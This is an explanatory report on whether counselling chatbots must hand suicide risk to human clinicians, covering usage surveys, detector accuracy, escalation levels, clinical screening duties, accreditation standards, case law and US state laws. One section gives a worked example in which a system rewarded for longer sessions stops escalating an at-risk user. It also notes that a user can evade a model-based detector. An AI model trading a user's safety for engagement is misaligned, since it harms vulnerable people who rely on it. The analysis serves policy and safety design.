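# Whether counselling chatbots must pass suicide risk to a human clinician: clinical standards, law and evidence

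## How counselling chatbots meet suicide risk, and what escalation means

A counselling chatbot is a program that talks with a person, usually in writing, about feelings, problems or mental health. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate replies. Some users tell these chatbots that they are thinking about suicide. Clinicians who hear this have professional duties that govern what to do next, but software holds no licence and has no such duties. Legislators, companies and clinicians have therefore had to work out what a chatbot should do, and they disagree about whether it may handle the conversation alone or must bring in a human.

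### Kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, and people also bring them personal troubles. Companion apps offer a simulated character to befriend. Wellness chatbots help with stress or low mood, but their makers do not claim that they treat an illness. Purpose-built therapy systems follow a recognised treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (which works on the links between thoughts, feelings and habits), and their makers may intend them to treat a diagnosed disorder.

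The categories of chatbot are loosely defined. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps, and The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* places companion apps under the general-purpose heading. Slides on the website of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, separate regulated from unregulated chatbots by what their makers claim. A maker that claims its chatbot can "diagnose, treat or cure" a disorder must first show that it is safe and effective, and the presenter knew of no AI chatbot that had been cleared in this way. Woebot and Sonia address stress or emotional wellbeing without making medical claims, so they count as unregulated.

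A product's category does not determine what users disclose to it. Ruth, an invented user who is thirty-four, lives alone and has no health insurance, could type the same sentence into any of these products.

### From message to reply

Suppose Ruth types a message on a counselling website at eleven at night. Her browser sends it to the service's server, which assembles the language model's input: a standing set of instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and, in some systems, notes from earlier sessions. The server may also look up vetted material, such as a therapy worksheet or a helpline number, so that the model does not have to reproduce it from memory. The model then generates a reply, which the server can check before sending it to Ruth. The server may update its notes afterwards.

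Counselling systems differ widely in how much information they keep from one message or session to the next. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that handle a single message, chatbots that keep track of one session, and agents that keep a lasting profile and memory of the user and plan across sessions. In XInsight, a published counselling system, a Recording agent turns dialogue into case notes, and a Routing agent uses the notes to select the next kind of therapy.

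A chatbot may need to remember earlier conversations to recognise a warning sign. If a user writes on Monday that she is thinking of suicide, and on Thursday writes only that she feels calm and has put her affairs in order, a chatbot without Monday's conversation has little evidence that she is at risk. OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise such patterns across conversations.

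The service can check for suicide risk at several points along this path. A separate detector may scan Ruth's message before the model processes it, training may have made the model likely to respond to warning signs, and the server may inspect the reply. But a language model on its own only produces text. To telephone Ruth, the service needs extra code, someone on duty and her number.

### How many people this concerns

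The surveys disagree, mostly (I would guess any pollster would say) because they ask about different things.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. KFF's figure includes people who looked up the symptoms of depression, while the other figure probably does not. Consistent with this, KFF found that 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

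Younger people use chatbots this way more often. KFF's share rises to 28% among adults under 30, and the narrower measure in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* doubles for the same age group. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share among people aged 12 to 21 at 19.2% in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, and close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. RAND's question was broad, covering advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was far lower in one survey in England, where nearly 3% of adolescents had turned to chatbots for mental-health support, as Sandle reported in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026).

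Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health, and the share rises to almost half among users in severe psychological distress, according to a study that Gawel described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026).

Of the young people in RAND's survey who sought such advice, 63% had told nobody that they did so. Only 42% of the adults who had used AI for mental health told KFF that they later followed up with a mental-health professional, though that figure rests on 234 people and has a margin of error of 8 points. People who keep their chatbot use private may still have told someone about their distress, but for some users the chatbot is probably the only place where they have disclosed anything.

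OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives the best-known figure on suicide itself. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the number at 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is now over a year old, but researchers and policy groups still relied on it in June 2026. The Pew Charitable Trusts, for instance, described these users as people who "express suicidal thoughts", which is broader than what OpenAI counted. Someone who wishes to be dead but has no plan or intent would not be among the 1.2 million, so the number with any suicidal thoughts is presumably larger. OpenAI also warned that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

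### Thoughts, questions and detectors

Clinicians distinguish passive suicidal ideation, which is wishing to be dead, from active suicidal ideation, which is thinking of killing oneself. Ruth's ideation is passive if she writes that she would be glad not to wake up tomorrow, and active if she writes that she is thinking about ending her life. A plan or an intention to act makes the situation even more serious.

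Screening, risk assessment and detection from conversation are different ways to identify suicide risk. Screening means asking a person a few fixed questions, often from a published instrument, to determine whether they need a fuller assessment. If the person reports thoughts of killing themselves right now, the result is an acute positive. In a risk assessment, a clinician asks about the person's thoughts, plans, history and circumstances in more depth to guide their care. In detection from conversation, software infers risk from whatever the person has written, without asking set questions.

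A chatbot can both detect signs of suicide risk and ask the user about them directly. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a guide that separately scores detecting possible risk, confirming it with a direct question and guiding the user to human care. They simulated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and artificial users, whose profiles ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from guarded to open. The guide rates flagging risk where there is none as "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and missing a sign of risk as "high potential for harm".

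A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. A lower threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity.

When true cases are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% (both invented for the example). It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags are right. In a counselling service where 5% of users are at risk, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be right. The share of flags that are right therefore depends on who uses the service as well as on the detector's accuracy, and how much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does with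 it.

### The four levels of escalation

Escalation is any step that moves an at-risk user from the chatbot towards human help. Suppose Ruth has now written that she is thinking of killing herself.

At the level of **referral**, the chatbot shows Ruth the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and encourages her to call, but she has to make the call herself. Referral costs the service almost nothing, works at any hour, and doesn't require anyone to know who she is. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a New York law requires chatbot makers, at minimum, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users in crisis to services such as hotlines.

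In a **live handover**, the chatbot brings a counsellor into Ruth's chat during the conversation. The counsellor can perhaps see the last few messages, and Ruth doesn't have to dial a number or repeat her story. The service must have somebody available at eleven at night. If nobody answers, Ruth has to wait in a queue when she needs help.

In **clinician outreach**, the software alerts a clinician who works for the service, and the clinician telephones or messages Ruth, whether or not she is still online. The service needs her contact details and a clinician with the time and authority to act. Ruth may get a call she did not ask for.

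At the level of **emergency contact**, the service alerts a relative, an outside crisis team or the police, with or without Ruth's consent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a consensual version, in which an adult user nominates another adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then examine the situation, and the contact receives a short message, without any transcript, only if the reviewers share the concern. OpenAI (2025) set out a similar arrangement for linked teenage accounts, in which parents may receive the alert. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, points out that nobody outside the company knows how long those alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to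 send one.

Trusted Contact has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or act before a case is closed. But the reviewer does not speak to Ruth, and the friend who gets the message may have no clinical training, so a service can involve two people without putting her in touch with a clinician.

### What makes a constraint hard

A hard constraint is a rule that the system cannot override or weigh against other goals, and that no prompt can make it break. Many apparent rules in chatbots do not meet this definition.

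The simplest method is a line in the system prompt telling the model to escalate whenever a user mentions suicide. The model will usually comply, but other text also influences its reply, including Ruth's own messages. If she insists that she was joking, or asks the chatbot to drop the subject, the model may go along with her. Training the model to escalate makes it more dependable, but it can still fail, which a hard constraint on its conduct would prevent. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of its GPT-5 model complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

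With a scoring penalty, the designers instead give the system points for good outcomes and subtract points for failing to escalate someone at risk. Let *p* be the estimated probability that Ruth is at risk, *L* the penalty for missing her and *c* the points lost by interrupting the conversation. The system escalates only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 5, it escalates when *p* is above 5%. If the company then rewards longer sessions, raising *c* to 20, the threshold rises to 20%. The system no longer escalates Ruth, whose estimated probability is 12%, even though the penalty for missing her is unchanged. Under a hard constraint, the software would discard every option without escalation as soon as the trigger fired, and only then compare the scores of the rest.

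A default setting may run as reliably as any hard constraint while it is on, but staff can switch it off. For example, a clinic might buy a system that alerts its clinicians automatically, then switch off the night-time alerts because staff find them tiresome. Trusted Contact is weaker still, because it does nothing until the user turns it on, and the user can remove the contact at any time.

In practice, a hard constraint has to be written in ordinary program code outside the language model, where no conversation can change it. The code can ensure that every flag leads to an alert, but the detector may still fail to flag Ruth. If the detector is a language model judging her messages, she can avoid being flagged by playing down what she wrote.

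### What "must escalate" leaves open

A rule that a chatbot "must escalate" suicide risk is incomplete unless it specifies a trigger, a level and a deadline. The three invented rules below all fit that phrase.

| Trigger | Level | Deadline | What happens to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of passive or active ideation | Referral | In the next reply | She sees a helpline number at once |
| An acute positive on screening | Live handover | Two minutes | A counsellor joins the chat that night |
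| A detector's flag, confirmed by a reviewer | Clinician outreach | Next working day | A clinician telephones her in the morning |

Someone could consistently support the first rule and oppose the third. A broad trigger is tolerable when a false alarm only shows someone a phone number they don't need. If the same trigger led to a call to the police, the thousands of false alarms in the earlier example would become thousands of unwanted visits. A narrow trigger would avoid most of those visits, but it would more often miss people like Ruth on nights when they write only that they are tired of everything.

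Deadlines also differ in who has to meet them. Software can show a helpline number within a second, every time, but for a clinician to call by a deadline, an organisation has to hire enough people. OpenAI says it strives to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, a target that depends on its staff. A service that promises a clinician within two minutes at any hour needs enough clinicians on duty day and night. If it doesn't have them, it can let Ruth wait, fall back on referral or stop offering the chatbot at night.

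## What clinicians and telehealth services must do about suicide risk

When a client tells a psychologist on a video call that she is thinking of killing herself, the psychologist's duties come from accreditation standards, national guidance, ethics codes and negligence law. No single document lists them all, and they vary by country, but these sources describe much the same sequence: screen, ask directly, assess, judge how urgent the danger is, make a safety plan, involve others if needed, follow up, document, and consult a colleague or supervisor.

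### The sequence of duties

Clinicians screen for suicide risk because patients often don't mention suicidal thoughts themselves. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had not told others about them. Asking every patient a few fixed questions will identify some of these people, although patients can still hide suicidal thoughts by answering no.

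If the screen is positive, or if the patient hints at suicidal thoughts, the clinician asks about suicide in plain words. Talking openly about suicide does not plant the idea and often brings relief, according to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, the 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners. The guidance suggests first mentioning that many people have such thoughts, which makes it easier for the patient to say yes. Practitioners should avoid questions that invite a no ("You're not feeling suicidal, are you?") and should not take a denial at face value.

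In the fuller risk assessment, the clinician also explores what makes the patient more or less likely to act on suicidal thoughts. NHS England wants the practitioner and patient to turn these factors into a shared "safety formulation". Ruth's might record that she has struggled to stay safe since losing her job, that she is most likely to act after drinking, and that phone calls with her sister help.

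The clinician then judges whether Ruth needs someone tonight, an appointment this week or ordinary follow-up. A clinician who learns of immediate danger at any point acts at once and completes the assessment later.

A safety plan sets out what a patient can do in the next suicidal crisis. It usually has six steps: warning signs, coping strategies the patient can use alone, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professional contacts, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. Clinicians used to ask instead for a "safety contract", in which patients promised not to harm themselves. The *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment*, an interview guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, warns that such promises don't work and may give false reassurance.

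Adults normally decide whether to involve relatives or friends, and a practitioner needs their consent unless there is an immediate risk or a legal obligation. NHS England warns that contacting someone without careful thought can increase the risk if the patient feels betrayed. It also expects practitioners to consult colleagues about complex decisions and to document every decision clearly. In the United States, NIMH recommends a follow-up phone call within 48 hours to every patient who screened positive, and a further check at the next appointment.

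### The questionnaires and their cut-offs

Services use a handful of instruments for the early steps.

| Instrument | What it asks | Positive result | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, item 9 | How often in the past two weeks the person has thought of being better off dead or of self-harm, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | Commonly 1 or more | Further questions about suicide |
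| Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) | Wishing to be dead; feeling that oneself or one's family would be better off if one were dead; thoughts of killing oneself in the past week; any past attempt | Any yes, which leads to a fifth question about thoughts right now | Yes to the fifth: urgent full evaluation. No: brief safety assessment |
| Columbia screener | Wishing to be dead; thoughts of killing oneself; thinking about how; some intention of acting; a worked-out plan; any suicidal behaviour or preparation | Any yes | Referral, or immediate consultation and safety precautions for intention, a plan or behaviour in the past three months |
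| Brief Suicide Safety Assessment | A clinician's interview after a positive ASQ | No score | One of four decisions about care |

Many services already use the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, so its last item is a convenient screen for suicide risk. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) used a cut-off of 1 on this item with users of a wellness chatbot. But the item combines passive suicidal ideation with thoughts of self-harm, which may involve no wish to die, and it does not cover past attempts. In *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, a study of young people with diabetes, item 9 identified only 19 of the 34 participants flagged by the ASQ. Much of the gap came from the ASQ's question about past attempts. When the researchers excluded that question, item 9 identified about 92% of the participants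 with type 1 diabetes whom the ASQ still flagged.

The ASQ's four questions come from a list of 17 candidates. In the original study, *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, they had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6% among young patients in emergency departments, measured against a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. The four questions can therefore find nearly everyone whom the longer questionnaire would find, but these figures do not measure how well the questions predict who will later die.

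NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, the current version of the ASQ, also specifies what staff should do after each result. After an acute positive, the patient cannot leave before a safety evaluation. Staff keep the patient in sight, remove dangerous objects if they can, and alert the responsible clinician. After a non-acute positive, the patient needs a brief safety assessment but not constant observation. An adult who refuses this assessment may go home, preferably with a follow-up call. Declining to answer the screening questions counts as a positive screen for a young person but not for an adult. Clinical judgment can always override a negative screen.

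The Brief Suicide Safety Assessment is a job for mental health clinicians, doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other trained clinical professionals. They see the patient alone and ask how often suicidal thoughts come, whether there is a plan, and how serious the patient is on a scale from 0 to 10. They also ask about past attempts, symptoms, support and reasons for living. After making a safety plan, the clinician chooses between an emergency evaluation, a further evaluation (preferably within 72 hours), a non-urgent referral and no further action. A patient with current suicidal thoughts goes to an emergency department, unless the clinician can reach the patient's own mental health provider and the two of them can set up another plan for the immediate danger.

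Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) would handle some of the same patients differently. Suppose Ruth is having thoughts of killing herself right now, but has no plan, no intention of acting and no history of suicidal behaviour. On the ASQ, she screens as an acute positive and needs an urgent evaluation. On the Columbia screener for primary care, her answers suggest a referral to behavioural health. A rule that a chatbot must escalate "a positive screen" would therefore send her to different levels of care depending on which questionnaire the chatbot's designers chose.

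According to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, organisations may also set their own thresholds for the Columbia scale, and people need no mental health training to ask its questions. Software could presumably ask them too, but the evaluation, observation and decision about hospital that follow a yes answer all assume that a trained person is available.

### What the Joint Commission requires, and of whom

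The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits American healthcare organisations. Its suicide-prevention goal, NPSG 15.01.01, has applied to accredited behavioural health organisations in its present form since July 2019. Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goal for suicide prevention* (2018), updated in December 2025, sets out seven requirements:

- check the physical environment for hazards and reduce them;
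- screen everyone aged 12 and over for suicidal ideation with a validated tool;
- assess everyone who screens positive, using an evidence-based process that asks directly about ideation, plan, intent, past behaviour, and risk and protective factors;
- document each person's overall level of risk and the plan to reduce it;
- follow written policies on staff training, reassessment and the monitoring of people at high risk;
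- follow written policies on counselling and follow-up care at discharge;
- monitor whether all this happens and works, and correct it where it doesn't.

According to the accompanying explanation, organisations should not reword a validated screening tool, because small changes can affect its accuracy. In the fuller assessment, they may adapt the questions to their patients as long as they keep the original intent. A language model that paraphrases the ASQ to sound friendlier would break the rule on screening tools. The chatbot that Glasner and colleagues studied avoided this problem by showing the PHQ-9 as a fixed form that the language model could not change.

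Screening alone does not satisfy the goal. The Joint Commission (2023) lists administering the screening tool and doing nothing else among the common reasons organisations fail it. According to the Joint Commission's *Utilizing validated tools for suicide risk screening*, the people who screen must also know what to do with the result. But the goal sets no deadline in minutes or hours for an assessment, so two accredited services could respond at very different speeds.

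Hospitals have had their own version since January 2026. Moura (2025) reported in *Suicide Prevention Month* that National Performance Goal 8 would replace the older goal for hospitals but not for behavioural health organisations. The hospital requirements in Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* are nearly identical, though screening covers only patients whose main reason for treatment is a behavioural health condition. Joint Commission's *2026 Telehealth National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) include the same suicide goal.

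These requirements bind only organisations that seek accreditation. A company that offers a chatbot without accreditation has no duty to the Joint Commission, even if it copies the goal into its own safety protocol.

### What distance adds

The Joint Commission (2024) expects the same quality and safety from telehealth as from in-person care, but some instructions for in-person care cannot be followed remotely. A psychologist on a video call cannot stop Ruth from leaving, remove dangerous objects from her room or keep her in sight if she shuts her laptop.

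The psychologist makes up for this by preparing. At the start of each session, she confirms where Ruth is and a number to call her back on. The address on file is not enough, because Ruth may be at her sister's or in a parked car. An American clinician who dials 911 usually reaches the dispatcher for her own area, so she also needs a direct number for emergency services near Ruth. The American Psychological Association's *Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology*, issued in 2013 and revised in 2024, advise psychologists to identify emergency resources in the client's area when the service begins. Psychologists can also ask the client to name a support person.

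Before a crisis, they also agree on what to do if the connection fails. Suppose the picture freezes just after Ruth has mentioned a suicide plan. The psychologist can't tell whether Ruth hung up, lost her signal or is in danger. Under their agreement, she phones Ruth, then the emergency contact. If neither answers, she asks local services for a welfare check, a visit to see whether a person is safe. Without Ruth's location or an emergency contact, she can do little except keep calling.

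Accreditors look for such preparation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Behavioral providers eligible for Joint Commission’s new telehealth accreditation* lists remote emergency management among the accreditation requirements. According to Joint Commission's *Telehealth Organization Survey Activity Guide* (2026), surveyors may pick a patient whose emergency during a session led staff to notify services at the patient's location. They may also pick someone at high risk of suicide and follow that person's care through the records. They then interview the clinicians about assessment, reassessment, staffing and whether staff could get the information they needed in time.

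Licensing limits which clinicians may respond. Each American state licenses psychologists separately, and the law of the place where the client is generally applies. An interstate agreement called PSYPACT lets psychologists with the right authorisation treat clients by video in other member states, and most states have joined. It does not cover every profession, or clients abroad. A website can accept users from anywhere, but any clinician it offers them must be legally allowed to treat them where they are.

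### Duty of care, confidentiality and Tarasoff

A clinician who accepts Ruth as a patient owes her a duty of care, a legal obligation to act as a reasonably competent practitioner would. If the clinician breaches that duty and Ruth is harmed as a result, the clinician may be liable for negligence. Teismann and colleagues note that courts ask whether the clinician assessed the patient carefully and acted reasonably on what the clinician could have known at the time, and do not typically expect clinicians to predict suicide. Complaints to disciplinary bodies also tend to arise more from too little engagement with the patient than from a failure to predict suicide.

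The same clinician owes Ruth confidentiality and should explain the exceptions early. In England, the duty to share information overrides confidentiality when there is an immediate risk to life, and NHS England advises discussing the disclosure with the patient first if possible. The American privacy rule, HIPAA, allows but does not require a clinician to disclose information to someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also permits disclosure without consent to protect a client from harm, where the law allows it.

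Many people associate the exception with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning them. Other states have since adopted their own versions, some requiring therapists to act and others only permitting it.

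*Tarasoff* concerned danger to a third party, so it does not settle what a therapist owes to a suicidal patient. A California appeal court addressed this in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), after a psychiatrist's patient died by suicide and her parents sued because he had not told them of the risk. The court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to a duty to warn relatives, but accepted that a psychiatrist's ordinary duty of care includes taking reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide. Depending on the patient, those steps might be a safety plan and more frequent sessions, a call to a relative or admission to hospital, so the law leaves how far to escalate largely to professional judgment.

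### Trainees and other unlicensed helpers

The closest human equivalent of a counselling chatbot is an unlicensed helper. A trainee psychologist talks with patients alone but works under a licensed supervisor, who is usually legally responsible for the treatment. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, patients must be told that their therapist is in training and given the supervisor's name. Psychologists must delegate only work that the other person can do competently, and must make sure it is done competently.

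If Ruth discloses suicidal thoughts to a trainee, the trainee will normally contact the supervisor before the session ends. The supervisor can listen, question Ruth directly or take over. To match this supervision, a chatbot would need a named, licensed person who could read the conversation and intervene before it ended. Reviewing a sample of transcripts at the end of the month would be far too late for that.

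But not everyone who counsels people is supervised. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, as non-therapist counsellors, had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court worried, among other things, that such a duty could deter people in need from seeking help, for fear that a private disclosure would get them committed to a psychiatric hospital. Many crisis lines rely on trained volunteers, with a supervisor on shift for difficult calls.

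So a human without a licence may sometimes handle a whole conversation with a suicidal person. The crisis-line volunteer differs from a chatbot working alone mostly in having training and a supervisor on shift. The pastors had neither a clinical role nor a clinical duty, and a product that offers therapy would have trouble claiming the same.

### Why English guidance rejects risk scores

The American requirements start with a screening tool and end with a documented level of risk. English guidance rejects part of that approach. *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, tells professionals not to use risk tools, or labels of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Professionals are not obliged to follow the guideline, but they are expected to take it fully into account.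 NHS England has extended this advice from people who have self-harmed to all mental health patients, and calls the use of static risk categories "unacceptable".

It reports that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk at their last contact. This is weaker evidence against risk assessment than it seems, because if clinicians rate most patients as low risk, many deaths will occur in that group even when the ratings have some predictive value.

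Better evidence comes from studies that follow both groups. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 such studies. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the rest. The categories therefore distinguished levels of risk, but about 95% of high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and nearly half of the suicides occurred among lower-risk patients. The assessments had not improved over four decades of research.

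Shorter forecasts are worse. Let *b* be the share of patients who die by suicide in a given period. With the sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79% from the pooled studies, the number of false alarms for each correct one is

0.21 × (1 − *b*) ÷ (0.56 × *b*).

For psychiatric patients in the year after leaving hospital, *b* is 0.48%, and Teismann and colleagues calculate about 77 false alarms for each correct one. The figure is about 660 for the first week and roughly 4,600 for a single day. It rises because the assessment flags just as many people, but far fewer of them die within the shorter period. These numbers are modelled, and the one-day figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but someone deciding whether to send help tonight needs to know the risk over about a day.

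Choosing a different threshold does not solve the problem. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tested four scales on 3,962 people who had come to hospital after self-harm, 18 of whom died by suicide within six months. The most sensitive scale identified 16 of the 18, but it also flagged 89% of everyone else. Another scale flagged a minority of people, but it classed 15 of the 18 who died as low risk.

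Suicidal states also change quickly. In studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, between 11 and 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported no earlier suicidal thoughts or plan. The questionnaire Ruth fills in when she joins a service may therefore no longer reflect her state a few days later.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that the English guidance goes further than its evidence supports. NICE's review of risk assessment included only two studies, and neither tested what happens to patients when a service adopts a tool. The committee relied mainly on its own experience when it claimed that tools do more harm than good, and NHS England then widened the advice without a new review. Seyedsalehi and Fazel prefer the 2024 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which treats screening with validated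 tools as part of routine care and leaves open the effect of prediction models. Fazel helped to develop some of the newer prediction tools, as the article declares.

Their criticism of the process is fair, but it does not make a low score reassuring. One of the newer tools, OxMIS, estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. In the validation study, *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, 45% of the people who died by suicide had a predicted risk below the 1% cut-off, and only about 2% of those above it died by suicide. The developers advise against cut-off scores partly for this reason. Seyedsalehi and Fazel do not want services to adopt such tools before testing how they affect patients. The remaining disagreement is over whether a good model could help direct scarce resources, and settling it will take trials.

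For now, a service operating in both the US and England would face conflicting instructions. The Joint Commission wants an overall risk level in the record, while NHS England wants a narrative account with no level. A clinician can partly reconcile the two by writing how worried she is and over what period, as in NHS England's example, "I'm very concerned about their safety today".

### What this means for a rule triggered by a score

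NICE advises against using a score to decide who gets care. If a chatbot escalates only people who score above a threshold, this objection applies most strongly to those below it. Ruth, for example, might never speak to anyone from the service because her score was too low. The ASQ avoids this by letting clinical judgment override a negative result. A chatbot would need other triggers for escalation, such as a direct request for a person or a worrying message later in the conversation, and these should apply whatever the earlier score.

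Above the threshold, it matters what the score measures. When Ruth reports that she is having thoughts of killing herself right now, she is describing her present state, which justifies a conversation without any forecast of her death. Teismann and colleagues compare this with chest pain, which doctors investigate according to how serious it looks, without first predicting who will die. The 4,600 false alarms were people who did not die that day, but many of them may well have wanted help.

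The argument is weaker for drastic steps, such as sending police or forcing a patient into hospital, because these can do harm and most severely suicidal patients will not die soon. Teismann and colleagues would reserve coercion for patients who lack the capacity to make their own decisions. A clinician has to assess that capacity rather than infer it from a score. They also warn that screening can give an institution a false sense of security, and suggest offering everyone in a high-risk population regular chances to talk.

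It is therefore reasonable for a score to lead promptly to a conversation with a trained person, who can decide whether stronger action is needed. A chatbot that asks the questions and scores the answers by itself provides less than this, and NHS England regards specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans as "never enough on their own".

### Duties against which a system can be checked

The list below combines the American and English standards with the telehealth and legal duties.

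1. **Screen.** Put validated questions to every user in their original wording, and repeat them, because the answers go out of date.
2. **Ask directly.** Ask about suicide in plain words whenever a warning sign appears, even after a negative screen.
3. **Assess.** Have a trained clinician explore thoughts, plan, intent, past behaviour and what makes the person more or less safe.
4. **Judge acuity.** Decide how soon the person needs help, and arrange an urgent evaluation by a human for anyone who reports thoughts of killing themselves right now.
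5. **Keep care open.** Never use a low score to refuse, delay or end help.
6. **Stay in contact.** Keep the person engaged until someone else has taken over, with an agreed procedure for a lost connection.
7. **Make a safety plan.** Write it with the person, include ways to make the surroundings safer, and do not accept a promise in its place.
8. **Involve others.** Explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, and seek consent before contacting anyone unless there is an immediate risk to life or a legal obligation.
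9. **Prepare for distance.** Know the person's current location, a callback number, an emergency contact and the local emergency services, and have a clinician who may lawfully practise there.
10. **Follow up.** Call within about 48 hours of a positive screen, and arrange any further evaluation promptly, preferably within 72 hours.
11. **Document.** Record what the person disclosed, what the service decided and why, and the plan, where the next clinician will see it.
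12. **Consult and supervise.** Give any unlicensed helper a named, licensed supervisor who can step in during the conversation.
13. **Check performance.** Train the staff, monitor whether they carry out these duties, and correct failures.

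## What regulators require of mental-health chatbots

Most of a psychologist's duties do not apply to a company that runs a chatbot without clinicians or accreditation, so lawmakers have begun to write rules for chatbots. In the United States, the rules come from the states and from the FDA, which regulates a chatbot only if it is a medical device. New York requires chatbots to refer suicidal users. Illinois and Nevada reserve therapy for licensed people, but that does not oblige a clinician to respond when a chatbot user is suicidal. The FDA's outside advisers came closest to calling for a clinician's involvement, but they were discussing a hypothetical product and their advice is not binding.

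### New York's referral duty

*Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) compared four of the first states to regulate AI in mental health care and found that they disagree about the source of the danger. Some of their rules hold clinicians responsible for the risks of bringing AI into treatment. Others treat the chatbot as a consumer product that may mislead or harm people, and hold the company responsible.

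New York's Artificial Intelligence Companion Models Law, a consumer rule in force since November 2025, covers products that give ongoing emotional support through humanlike conversation. Operators must have a safety protocol that includes referring users to appropriate care when the product detects suicidal thoughts or risk. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

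If a user tells a companion app in New York that she is thinking of killing herself, the operator must refer her, and giving her a crisis-line number appears to be enough, judging by the Pew Charitable Trusts' description of the law. The requirement applies fairly broadly, since "suicidal thoughts" would seem to include a wish not to wake up tomorrow. But Aldhalimi mentions no minimum accuracy for detection, so an operator with a poor detector would simply make fewer referrals.

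The law also requires the app to tell Ruth that she is talking to an AI, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and again every three hours. If she chats from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m., she sees the notice at 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. The notice might remind her that no person is listening, but it does not connect her to one.

### Utah's optional protocol

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB452, took effect in May 2025. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, may not sell identifiable health data and face limits on advertising. The state's consumer protection division can fine them up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $15,000 per day in New York.

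HB452 addresses clinical safety through an affirmative defence, which protects a defendant from liability if the defendant can prove certain facts. To qualify, a company must adopt the law's safety protocols and describe how licensed mental health professionals took part in developing the chatbot. Aldhalimi considers these safety measures voluntary in effect, because a company that doesn't want the protection can ignore them.

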